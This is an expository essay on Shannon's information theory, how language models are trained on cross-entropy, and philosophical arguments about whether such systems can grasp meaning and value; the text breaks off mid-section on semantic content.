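# Information theory and whether AI can grasp meaning and value

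## What information theory measures and how language models use it

Information theory is the mathematical study of how to measure, store and transmit information. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded the field in 1948 with a paper on communication by telegraph, telephone, radio and television. The unit of information is the bit, the amount in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Engineers use the theory to compress files, correct errors in transmission and design ciphers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also depend on it. In the first stage of training, developers make one of the theory's measures, cross-entropy, as small as they can.

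Shannon deliberately left meaning out of information theory. Some people conclude from this that machines trained with its measures cannot grasp what words mean or what matters to the people who use them. Judging that conclusion requires knowing fairly exactly what the theory leaves out and what a model gains from training.

### Shannon's problem and Weaver's three levels

*The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) combines Shannon's 1948 paper with an essay by Warren Weaver, a mathematician and science administrator, that explains it for general readers. Shannon starts by treating communication as "reproducing at one point either exactly or approximately a message selected at another point". He notes that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to things or correlate with them, but calls this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". His reason is that whoever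 builds a telegraph line does not know which messages people will send, so the line has to work for every message they might choose. The builder needs to know which messages are possible and how probable each one is.

Weaver gives the example of a choice between only two possible messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". The sender can transmit 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and if the two are equally likely, the choice between them amounts to one bit. A single digit is enough because the receiver already has both texts and only needs to learn which one the sender picked. Weaver therefore warned against saying that either message contains one bit. Unlike meaning, which belongs to an individual message, the amount of information is a property of the whole situation of choice.

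He then sorted the problems of communication into three levels:

- Level A, the technical problem: how accurately can a system transmit the symbols?
- Level B, the semantic problem: how precisely do the symbols convey the meaning the sender intended?
- Level C, the effectiveness problem: how well does the meaning, once received, affect conduct in the desired way?

Level C brings in value because, as Weaver noted, somebody has to judge what counts as "desired". Shannon's mathematics applies directly only to Level A. Weaver compared it to a discreet telegraph clerk who accepts every telegram and pays no attention to whether the news is sad, joyous or embarrassing.

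Weaver argued that the engineering could still bear on meaning, even if meaning was irrelevant to the engineering. Readers who quote the clerk often leave this out. He reasoned that any limit on how accurately symbols can be transmitted also limits what they can convey. He also suspected that the statistical study of language, especially of how context affects the next word, would contribute to a real theory of meaning. These were hunches, and he offered no measure for Level B. Later authors have tried to supply one, including Bao, Basu and colleagues in *Towards a Theory of Semantic Communication* and Bai (2025) in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*.

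### Four measures and one example

A hypothetical weather station on an island sends the mainland one word a day. It sends "calm" on half of all days, "rain" on a quarter, "fog" on an eighth and "storm" on an eighth. Each day's word is independent of the last.

The surprisal of a word *x* is the number of bits that corresponds to its probability *p(x)*:

surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x)

Each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word that was certain to come has a surprisal of zero.

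| Word | Probability | Surprisal | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 |
| rain | 1/4 | 2 bits | 10 |
| fog | 1/8 | 3 bits | 110 |
| storm | 1/8 | 3 bits | 111 |

Entropy is the average surprisal, with each word weighted by how often it comes:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the station this gives ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits a day. Shannon worked through the same case with the letters A to D, and the codes in the table are his. No word's code is the beginning of another's, so the receiver can split a run of digits back into words without spaces. The codes average 1.75 digits a word, and no set of codes that lets the receiver recover every message has a lower average.

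Shannon showed that only logarithmic formulas of this form meet three modest requirements: the measure should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and give the same total when a choice is split into two steps. The station's figures illustrate the third requirement. Asking first whether the day is calm yields one bit. On the half of days that are not calm, a choice remains among three words with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, which is worth 1.5 bits. The total is 1 + ½ × 1.5, which is again 1.75 bits. Shannon gave this derivation little weight and thought the definitions should be judged by what one could do with them.

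Entropy describes the source. Cross-entropy brings in a second set of probabilities, *q*, which belongs to somebody's model of the source:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

Cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed to send each of the station's words when the code is based on the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. With a model that gives each of the four words a probability of ¼, the code uses 2 bits a day, a quarter of a bit more than necessary. Cross-entropy is never lower than entropy, and the two are equal only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Lowering a model's cross-entropy as far as possible therefore gives the true probabilities.

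Mutual information concerns two variables. It is the drop in uncertainty about one of them, *X*, that comes on average from knowing the other, *Y*:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the entropy left in *X* once *Y* is known, averaged over the values of *Y*. Suppose the station also flies a flag on every day that is not calm. Someone who knows whether the flag is flying but has not read the word has no uncertainty about the word on calm days and 1.5 bits on other days, which averages to 0.75 bits. The flag and the word therefore share 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit. Shannon used this difference to define how much information a noisy channel can carry.

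If the labels "calm" and "storm" are swapped throughout, the station sends "storm" on half of all days and "calm" on an eighth. That change matters to anyone with a boat, but the entropy is still 1.75 bits because the sum contains the same four terms in a different order. The model that gives every word ¼ still needs 2 bits, a model whose probabilities follow the swap still needs 1.75, and the flag still shares one bit with the word. The swap has to cover both source and model, because a model that kept its old probabilities while the station changed would need 2.5 bits. In general, for any one-to-one relabelling π, if p′(π(x)) = p(x) and q′(π(x)) = q(x), then H(p′, q′) = H(p, q).

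Information theory ignores meaning in the sense that its quantities depend on the probabilities and on how the variables are related, not on which word labels which outcome. Shannon proved a broader result, that any reversible recoding of a source leaves its entropy unchanged. As Bao and colleagues point out, the theory also ignores truth. If the keeper always wrote "storm" for calm weather and "calm" for storms, the mutual information between the words and the weather would be the same as if the keeper were honest.

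### Training on the next token

Weaver observed that after "in the event" the next word is quite likely to be "that" and very unlikely to be "elephant". A language model computes such probabilities for every item in its vocabulary at once.

Shannon built crude language models by hand. He first strung letters together at random, then matched the letter frequencies of English, then the frequencies of pairs and triples of letters, and then moved on to whole words. To generate text from word pairs, one can open a book at random and pick a word, turn to another page and read until that word appears, write down the word after it, and repeat with the new word. Shannon's word-pair sample contains the stretch "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought was not at all unreasonable. He stopped at word pairs because the next stage would have taken enormous labour.

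Current models do the same job with far more context. Training starts with a program called a tokenizer, which cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, report that the list for one small open model, OLMo 2 1B, has 100,278 tokens, and that a token covers 4.8 characters of web text on average. The choice of where to cut largely affects efficiency. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent model, the model's training text comes to about 12.5 trillion tokens with its own tokenizer and more than 15 trillion with any of the others compared.

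The model itself is a neural network with up to many billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for each possible next token. The training program looks up which token really came next and takes its surprisal under the model's probabilities. The average over a text of *n* tokens is the loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ q(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

This is an estimate of the cross-entropy between real text and the model. If the model gave "that" a probability of ⅛ after "in the event", and the next word was "that", the loss at that point is 3 bits; at a probability of ½ it would have been 1 bit. The program then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, moves every parameter a little in that direction, and goes on to the next batch of text. Afterwards, developers train the model on human judgments and rewards. *Learning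 Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) treats this stage as reweighting the probabilities learned in the first stage.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines a tally of how often each token follows a given string in the training data. Such a tally would be enough to predict the next token in very short contexts. But a string of several hundred tokens will usually occur once in the data or not at all, so a tally doesn't help with long contexts in new text. To keep the loss low there, a model needs regularities that carry over from one passage to another. Any regularity that improves the prediction lowers the loss, whether it is in spelling, grammar or something else.

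### Why good prediction is good compression

Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a game in which a person guesses an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and learns the right letter after each mistake. In one run the player got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash in place of each correctly guessed character. Someone who guessed exactly as the player did could restore the original from this reduced text by replacing each dash with their own guess. The better the player predicts, the less needs to be sent. From experiments of this kind, Shannon estimated the entropy of ordinary literary English at roughly one bit per letter, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely.

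Two copies of one language model can take the place of the twins. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, arithmetic coding. For the weather station, the method divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities, so "calm" gets 0 to 0.5, "rain" 0.5 to 0.75, "fog" 0.75 to 0.875 and "storm" the rest. To send "rain, calm", the sender takes the interval for "rain" and divides it again in the same proportions. "Calm" gets the first half, 0.5 to 0.625. This interval has a width of ¼ × ½ = ⅛ and contains exactly the numbers whose binary expansion begins 0.100. The three digits 100 therefore identify the message, and their length, three bits, equals the sum of the two surprisals, 2 + 1.

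The same holds for longer messages. Each token shrinks the stretch by a factor equal to its probability, and the number of digits needed is the sum of the tokens' surprisals, plus at most two for the whole message. With a language model, the proportions change at every step because the probabilities depend on the tokens before. The receiver runs the same model, so it gets the same proportions and can decode the tokens one by one. The average length of the compressed text per token is then the model's cross-entropy, so a parameter change that lowers the loss by a tenth of a bit per token also shortens the file by a tenth of a bit per token. Any good compressor is also a predictor, because a code that uses ℓ bits for a message in effect gives it a probability of 2 to the power −ℓ.

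Delétang and colleagues tested language models as compressors, using models that are now old. Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text, reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, reduced the speech to 30.3%. These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9%, but counting the parameters as part of the file made the result about fourteen times the size of the original. The model's size matters less for a training set of trillions of tokens, and it does not affect the mathematical point that the training loss and the code length are the same quantity.

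How much a model can learn by predicting text is partly an empirical question. Scheibner and colleagues describe Shannon's game as essentially the objective on which developers train language models. They tested four fairly small models on it, using much longer contexts than a person could manage. On web text, the code length per token kept falling as the context grew to around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, while on poetry it seemed to stop falling. They also measured the mutual information between pairs of characters directly. It drops steeply over the first five to ten characters of separation, but a small amount remains even when the characters are thousands apart. A document's topic could produce some of this, so it need not mean that distant words bear directly on each other. Still, a model that had learned only which words tend to be neighbours would miss all of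 this long-range information.

### Relabelling a whole vocabulary

The swap of "calm" and "storm" carries over to full-sized models. A language model stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in its vocabulary. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) shows that permuting the entire vocabulary and moving the stored vectors to match leaves every probability and the total loss unchanged, because the rest of the network uses only the vectors, not the tokens' names. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that, in a simplified version of the usual architecture and from suitable starting values, a predictor that is invariant under relabelling at the start of training remains so as its loss falls.

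Sahasrabudhe also argues that the loss does not depend on the direction of text, so that a corpus and its reversal pose the same training problem. This claim is less secure, because the proof reverses the order of prediction along with the text, which makes it the original calculation written backwards. It was already known that reversing a language does not change its entropy. When Shannon had a player guess letters in reverse order, the player found it much harder but got 66 right at the first attempt, against 70 going forwards.

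Relabelling tokens preserves the whole pattern of which tokens occur with which. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model can predict text from that pattern alone. Its models represented each symbol with a new random vector in every passage, so "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" had the same probability. Such a model predicts badly early in a passage but improves as the passage continues. After 511 characters, its cross-entropy was about 1.8 bits per character, compared with 1 bit for an ordinary model. The gap closed far more slowly with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

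The researchers then gave the model English in a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another symbol, and trained a small second network to read the key from the model's internal state. By the end of a passage, the second network recovered the key with 99.6% precision on average. Its training had supplied the real letters, but the model's internal state already encoded which symbol played which role. This is possible because letters and words occur in uneven patterns in English. If someone swapped "calm" and "storm" in every book in a library, a model could reach the same loss on the altered books as on the originals, but a reader of English would notice the swap within a few pages because "storm" kept appearing beside flat water and slack sails.

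## The argument that machines built on information theory miss meaning and value

Relabelling every word leaves the quantities of information theory unchanged, and some engineers and philosophers draw a conclusion about machines from this. Their argument has three premises:

1. The measures of information theory do not depend on what messages mean or what they are worth.
2. Contemporary AI is built on information theory.
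3. A system cannot grasp what the theory it is built on leaves out.

If all three hold, AI grasps neither meaning nor value. Proponents usually conclude that AI therefore cannot truly communicate with people or handle ethical questions. The conclusion about ethics follows only if something must grasp value to handle ethical questions well. Ethics would then have to differ from arithmetic, since a pocket calculator can do sums without grasping what a number is.

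Most authors state only one or two of the premises. Denning and Bell (2012) state the first in *The Information Paradox*: "Classical information theory has no room for meaning". They present it as a puzzle about how scientific researchers get new knowledge from processes that take no account of meaning. Chetkowski states the second in his philosophy dissertation, *Information and Entropy*, where he writes that AI's software and hardware "have their foundation in information theory". He also holds that only the human mind can create meaning.

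Choe (2019), in *Meaning vs. Information, Prediction vs. Memory, and Question vs. Answer*, starts with Shannon's theory and moves on to neural networks. He argues that data in an engineered system have no meaning of their own, and that the meaning is in the person who looks at them. Many AI systems, in his view, lack grounding, so they learn to match outputs to inputs without understanding either, which makes them brittle. Diamant (2015), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, claimed more bluntly that Shannon's neglect of meaning had "derailed AI research permanently and forever". The following decade did not support that claim.

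Cárdenas-García and Miller (2026) come closest to making the whole argument in *Infoautopoiesis and Undecidability*. They hold that Shannon's theory deals only with syntax and that everything people make, including computers, is a syntactic creation. On their view, the nature of AI "is also syntactic", and no artifact will ever generate meanings of its own. They use the same reasoning to conclude that chemists will never create life and that people do not live in a computer simulation. The reasoning deserves some suspicion because they draw such broad conclusions from it so quickly.

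### Leaving meaning out and ruling it out

Premise 1 is true of the formulas, which leave out value as well as meaning. If both answers are equally likely, learning whether a patient is allergic to penicillin provides one bit of information, and so does learning whether someone wants tea or coffee.

Accounts differ on why Shannon left meaning out. According to *Towards a Semantic Information Theory (Introducing Quantum Corollas)* (2022), Shannon "expelled" meaning because it stood in the way of optimisation. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) points out that he had been thinking about the transmission of semantic information before he developed the theory. In any case, his published claim was only that meaning is irrelevant to one engineering problem. That a measure ignores a property doesn't show that the property is absent or unimportant. A kitchen scale gives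 the same reading for a kilo of flour and a kilo of rat poison, though they have very different effects on health.

The theory even lets users specify what matters to the receiver. As *Beyond Transmitting Bits* (2022) points out, Shannon allowed for messages that arrive imperfectly, using a function ρ(x; y) that measures how undesirable it is to receive *y* when the sender meant *x*. The theory does not set these values. Shannon thought that experiments could in principle determine them, and a harbour master could decide that reading "calm" for "storm" is a hundred times as bad as reading "fog" for "rain".

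Meaning also affects the probabilities that go into the formulas. Schroeder (2024), in *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information*, asks whether "dog", "god" and the meaningless "ogd" contain the same amount of information. They do if one counts letters and ignores their order, but not if the probabilities depend on context, as they do in a language model. After "the vet examined the", "dog" is likely, partly because vets treat animals, while "god" is very unlikely and "ogd" almost never appears.

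Schroeder knows that Shannon used context in this way, and he says that generative AI in a sense realises Shannon's idea. He objects that a probable sentence need not be true, and he takes hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots produce with apparent confidence, as proof that the idea was faulty. Hallucinations do show that good prediction does not guarantee truth. But they do not settle whether a model grasps meaning, since people who understand every word they use also say false things.

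So premise 1 supports the fairly modest claim that nobody can conclude from a model's loss alone either that the model grasps what its text is about or that it doesn't.

### How much of a model the loss describes

"Built on information theory" can mean, as it does for Chetkowski, that a machine's hardware and software depend on the theory. In that sense, telephones and hospital records are also built on it. *Semantic Information Recovery in Wireless Networks* (2022) says the theory spread into machine learning because it is general and applies regardless of the kind of information people send. Premise 2 has to refer to the training objective, cross-entropy, if it is to identify anything special about language models.

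Cross-entropy is a score that developers can use to train very different systems. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a table of word pairs can only use "cabinet" to predict the next word, so it gives "was" a higher probability than "were". A network that can use the whole phrase can take "keys" into account and give "were" the higher probability. Developers could fit both systems to the same text with the same loss, so the difference in their predictions comes from their architecture.

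Training data matter just as much. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. The first is good at answering questions about pitchers of the 1970s but very bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Next-token prediction can't explain why the models differ, because both do it.

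Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that later training can change what a language model is for. They compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was made to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the maker has hardly changed the formula to suit them, so on this view it is still a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh because, after the first stage of training, developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. This is a good argument about what models are for, but it does not show that a model understands the advice it gives, and the three philosophers leave open whether models are sensitive to meaning.

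The system people use often contains more than the trained network. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models are next-token predictors trained with cross-entropy, but insists that a description must also cover the deployed system, including its tools. Its example is GeneGPT, which connected an older OpenAI model, Codex, to online genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

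Critics of AI often quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's remarks about next-token prediction, but he has disavowed the reductive reading of them. He had written that many tasks demanding intelligence in humans can be "reduced to" next-token prediction. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that "cast as" would have been better. Almost any task that people can write down can be cast as predicting what comes next, so describing it this way does little to explain how a system does it.

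### Applying the inference to people

When two friends talk on the telephone, an engineer can measure their signals in bits. The measurement leaves out everything the friends mean, but they still understand each other. Shannon estimated the entropy of English from the guesses of someone who could read the text.

Cárdenas-García and Miller fit a face-to-face conversation into Shannon's diagram. The speaker's voice box and mouth serve as source and transmitter, and the listener's ear serves as receiver. Only syntactic information passes through the air, and each person produces the meaning internally. *A model of interaction semantics* (2020) similarly argues that if only information can travel, meaning must come from how a system processes it. On this view, no signal carries meaning, whether people or machines are communicating, so the absence of meaning cannot distinguish the two. Cárdenas-García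 and Miller instead distinguish them by a cycle of sensing and acting that they find only in living things, a claim about life that nothing in Shannon's mathematics supports.

Choe's own example raises the same problem for premise 3 within the brain. Someone sits in a dark room and watches four light bulbs blink. The bulbs stand for something, but the observer has no way to find out what. In the brain, the room corresponds to the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. The bulbs correspond to four neurons that each respond to lines at one angle, and the observer corresponds to the rest of the visual system. By the same reasoning, the rest of the visual system could not determine what the neurons stand for, and everyone would be blind, which Choe calls absurd.

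His solution is to give the observer a joystick that steers a camera outside the room. Suppose the camera points at a long line tilted at 45 degrees, so that the 45-degree bulb is on. The bulb stays on if the observer moves the camera along the line, but goes off if the camera moves in another direction. The observer can therefore work out which direction belongs to which bulb without seeing the line, and Choe's group got a simple artificial agent to learn this. The bulbs carry measurable bits with or without the joystick, but without it the observer had no connection between the lights and movement. An artificial system can have that connection.

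A defender of the argument can reply that engineers designed language models around an information measure, whereas nobody designed brains that way. Measuring a telephone call, by contrast, only describes it. The distinction is fair, but natural selection shaped brains, and its measure of success is roughly the number of surviving descendants. That measure has no term for meaning or justice either. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber note that simple reinforcement learning has the same form as selection, since successful responses gain weight in a learner much as successful types become more common in a population. If no system could acquire what its measure of success leaves out, humans could not grasp meaning or value.

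Premise 3 therefore proves too much. Selection may still have given brains something that training does not give models, but the critic has to say what it is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls a closely related mistake the Redescription Fallacy. People commit it when they deny that a system could model some human capacity merely because they can describe its operations as statistics or linear algebra. The general features of an untrained network cannot settle such questions, so researchers have to look at what trained networks do.

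### Arguments from training and from failure

Critics of machine understanding can also set Shannon aside and argue from how models are produced or how they fail. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), written by four authors, two of whom work at Google, examines both approaches. Deflationism holds that all talk of mental states in language models is misplaced, while inflationism holds that at least some of it is warranted. The paper starts from an old idea about pen pals. People would credit a lifelong correspondent with a mind without ever meeting them, so it would be arbitrary to deny one to a machine that wrote equally good letters just for being a machine. This presumption that the machine has a mind can be defeated, and the paper assesses whether the usual arguments defeat it.

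The "robustness strategy" argues from failure. A student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's, so the tutor stops believing that the student understands arithmetic. Likewise, if a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes a detail, perhaps it never had the ability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that such evidence counts, but they give several reasons why it rarely settles the matter:

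- A system can have an ability and fail to show it. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry" because a tokenizer had cut the word into pieces and they had no direct access to the letters.
- People fail in similar ways. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" and do not notice that it should be Noah.
- A critic who suspects memorised answers has to say how different a new question must be from the training data, and people also do better on familiar material.
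- It is unclear how closely a machine's pattern of success and failure has to match the human one before it counts as having the same ability.

The "etiological strategy" is to argue from what causes a model's behaviour, either its training or the mechanism that produces its output. Some people use it to argue that mental states are superfluous because something simpler explains the behaviour, and others to argue that the causes rule out mental states. The paper gives an example of each of the four combinations.

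| | Mental state superfluous | Mental state excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Models report conscious experiences because their training text is full of such reports. | Models do not understand language because they did not learn it by working out what speakers intend. |
| Mechanism | Next-token prediction explains a model's assertions, so it needs no beliefs. | Matrix multiplication is disembodied, and only embodied systems can feel pain. |

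A simpler explanation of behavior makes a mental one unnecessary only if the two compete and the simpler one is better. Often they do not compete. A neuroscientist can explain in terms of neurons why someone reached for a glass without denying that the person was thirsty. Similarly, training a model to predict the next token includes tasks such as completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", and the model may learn to reason by getting better at them.

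The simpler explanation is also not always better. "It was trained to predict the next token" fits any output, so it doesn't predict any particular one. Suppose a model passes a test about a character who looks for an object where she left it, unaware that somebody has moved it. If the model can represent other people's beliefs, it should also pass quite different tests of that ability, which researchers can give it.

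To show that machines can't grasp meaning or value, an argument has to identify a necessary condition and show that models fail to meet it. Emily Bender and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", wrote that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it because the training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues answer that a model may well learn to represent what people think and want, especially when developers train it on human judgments, though they present this as plausible and do not demonstrate it. Cognitive scientists also still dispute whether a body is necessary for consciousness, so neither side can assume an answer.

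All this shows only that the case against machine minds is inconclusive, not that machines have minds. The paper also concedes that training on people's reports of experience plausibly explains a model's own reports, and that this explanation competes with the idea that the model has any experience. The same reasoning should also apply to "I understand" and "I care about your safety", since people write those constantly too. Performance on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence than a model's statements about itself.

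Their position, "modest inflationism", permits talk of beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, roughly as internal states that represent something and play the right part in behaviour. They are much more cautious about consciousness, and they count moral agency among the demanding cases too. So someone could accept their argument about belief and still doubt that a model grasps value.

### Reference, intention and stakes

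A stronger version of the argument is that training leaves out something specific that meaning or value requires, usually reference, communicative intention or having something at stake. None of these depends on measuring information in bits. For example, if training on text doesn't supply reference, changing the loss function wouldn't supply it either.

Hidaka (2016), in *From Information Theory to a Theory of Sense-making*, notes that the designer of Shannon's system gives the sender and receiver the same codebook in advance. This table pairs signals with events, so the receiver never has to work out what a signal stands for. Hidaka proposes defining understanding as inferring the codebook from the signals, and outlines a mathematical case in which a receiver can do this. Even in that case, the receiver learns only which signals belong to the same event, not which event it is, because any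 renumbering of the events fits the signals equally well.

A language model trained on text may be in a similar position. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes human cognition as developing through bodily interaction and shared practices, while text-based models learn from the linguistic traces of those practices. Testing the claim about reference requires asking what could connect a model's word "storm" to storms. Choe's answer is movement and sensing. The connection could also run through the people who wrote the text.

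**Intention.** *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) discusses the prompt "Mao Zedong was...". A person asked to finish this sentence gives an opinion. According to the paper, asking a chatbot to finish it is a request for a likely continuation from a system that has no attitude towards Mao and nothing it wants to communicate. Experiments can provide evidence on this claim by testing whether a model represents its reader and chooses words for their effect on that reader, but they cannot settle whether a sentence needs an intention behind it to mean anything.

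**Stakes.** An essay on language models in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, says that machines "do not and cannot care". A person who makes a promise is committed to it, and others will resent them for breaking it. A model that outputs the same words commits itself to nothing, and when it does damage, people blame its designers. The claim is about having anything to lose at all, rather than a stake in the matter at hand. A judge can understand what a dispute is worth to both parties precisely because she has no stake in it, but she knows what it is to lose something. A test of the claim would have to establish whether anything can go well or badly for a given system, and whether grasping value requires that.

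One of these claims can be true while another is false. Weaver's telegraph clerk passes on words that refer to a death without meaning to announce one. A novelist who writes about dragons intends to communicate something, but there are no dragons for the word to refer to. A bacterium has something at stake because it can starve, but it has no words. If someone connected a model to a weather station and showed that its word "storm" now tracked storms, that would bear on whether the word refers to storms, but not on whether the model intends anything or has anything at stake.

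## What a signal says about the world

A theory that measures how much a signal conveys might need only a small extension to explain what the signal conveys. Philosophers began trying to extend information theory in this way within four years of Shannon's paper. Their attempts bear on premise 1, the claim that the theory's measures do not depend on what messages mean or are worth.

### Measuring what a sentence rules out

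In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), Carnap and Bar-Hillel complained that people often drew conclusions about meaning from information theory, which officially excluded it. The two philosophers built a separate theory for declarative sentences, based on the idea that a sentence conveys information by ruling out possibilities.

Take a language with three basic sentences, each true or false independently of the others: A, "it is raining"; B, "the ferry is running"; and C, "the shop is open". There are eight ways things could be. The content of a sentence is the set of possibilities it excludes, so A excludes the four in which it is not raining. To turn content into an amount, give each possibility a weight so that the weights add up to 1, and let *m(s)* be the total weight of the possibilities in which the sentence *s* is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined two measures:

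cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ m(s)

With eight equal weights, the results are as follows.

| Sentence | Possibilities left | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or not A | 8 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A or B | 6 | 1/4 | 0.42 bits |
| A | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| A and B | 2 | 3/4 | 2 bits |
| A, B and C | 1 | 7/8 | 3 bits |
| A and not A | 0 | 1 | infinite |

They kept both measures because each one violates a reasonable expectation. Under cont, someone who already knows A gains only ¼ from learning B, although the rain has nothing to do with the ferry. Under inf, B carries one bit whether or not someone already knows A, but two sentences together can carry more than the sum of what each carries alone. Suppose there are 64 possibilities and each of two sentences leaves 32 of them, only one of which is common to both. Each sentence then carries one bit, but the pair carries six.

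The formula for inf is Shannon's surprisal with a different kind of probability. Shannon's probabilities are frequencies, while *m* reflects only the logical structure of the language. Even if the ferry runs 364 days a year, "the ferry is running" and its denial each carry one bit in this language. The theory also assumes an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics, so "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel compared this idealisation to the ideal gases of physics, which are useful although no real gas is ideal.

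A and B get the same numbers although one is about rain and the other about a ferry. The theory describes this difference in content only through the sets of excluded possibilities. The difference is lost in the measures, just as it is in entropy when someone swaps "calm" and "storm". The sets also depend on somebody having already settled what A, B and C mean. The theory doesn't explain how a sentence comes to be about rain.

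### Whether information has to be true

A contradiction rules out every possibility, so it gets the highest score on both measures. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and wrote that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". Information in their sense need not be true.

Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, calls this result the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. It means that "a triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon". Floridi blames the theory's indifference to truth. In his view false information is not information at all, just as a false policeman is not a policeman. He scores a message by its distance θ from the actual situation, on a scale from −1 to 1:

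informativeness = 1 − θ²

Suppose A, B and C are all true. The full description "A, B and C" has a distance of 0 and scores 1. For a true but vaguer message, the distance θ is the share of possibilities it leaves open, so "A" has a distance of ½ and scores 0.75, while "A or not A" has a distance of 1 and scores 0. For a false message, θ is minus the share of its claims that are wrong, so "A and B but not C" has a distance of −⅓ and scores 0.89. Floridi assigns every contradiction a distance of −1, so contradictions score 0 and the paradox disappears.

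However, the false "A and B but not C" now scores higher than the true "A". This can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The false "there will be 201 people" is much more useful to the caterer than the true "there will be between 100 and 200". Floridi separates informativeness from information, so the false figure is informative but is not information. That is consistent, but it makes the truth requirement look largely like a decision about how to use the word "information".

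The scale also gives an odd result at its lower end, where a message that is wrong about all three sentences scores 0, like a contradiction. A receiver who knew that the source always got everything wrong could still recover the whole truth from that message. Because the scoring compares a message with the facts, the message must have a meaning before it can be scored.

### Signs that make something certain

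People can infer fire from smoke and rain from dark clouds, though neither sign belongs to a language. The philosopher Paul Grice called this natural meaning, as in "those clouds mean rain", and noted that nobody can consistently add "but it won't rain". If natural meaning comes from regularities in the world, it might show how something can be about rain without anyone deciding that it should be.

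The American philosopher Fred Dretske brought Shannon's probabilities into the philosophy of mind in a 1981 book. He proposed that a signal *s* carries the information that *w* only if the probability of *w* is 1 given *s* and less than 1 without it. He also required that the certainty come from something like a law of nature, not coincidence.

Few natural signs are that reliable. *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* (Isaac, 2017) gives the example of damp, smouldering grass, which produces smoke but no fire. In a world where that can happen, smoke does not carry the information that there is a fire, even when there is one. Likewise, if the keeper of the island weather station sends "storm" by mistake once in a thousand times, the word never carries the information that there is a storm.

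A deeper difficulty is that if a signal carries the information that *w* only when *w* is certain, no signal can carry the information that *w* when *w* is false. This fits Floridi's use of the word "information", but beliefs and sentences can be false and still have content. Anyone who hopes to explain that content in terms of information therefore has to explain what information a false belief or sentence carries.

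Several philosophers tried to keep the certainty by limiting the circumstances in which it must hold. Ruth Millikan suggested that a sign need only be reliable within some region, such as one without smouldering grass, and that animals succeed by keeping track of such regions. Jon Barwise and John Perry suggested that smoke carries information about fire provided the tinder is dry. Animals form habits that take this condition for granted, and they go wrong when the tinder gets wet. Both proposals allow animals to make mistakes when they rely on a sign, but neither allows the sign itself to have false content.

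### Content as a change in probability

Isaac argues that Shannon's theory already contains an account of content and that philosophers have overlooked it. He traces the idea to Alan Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where Turing measured how strongly a piece of evidence favoured one hypothesis about the German settings over others. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reached the same account by studying how signals evolve. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how far the signal moves probabilities. Its content, as Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, sets it out, is the complete list of the changes, with one entry for each possible state of the world *w*:

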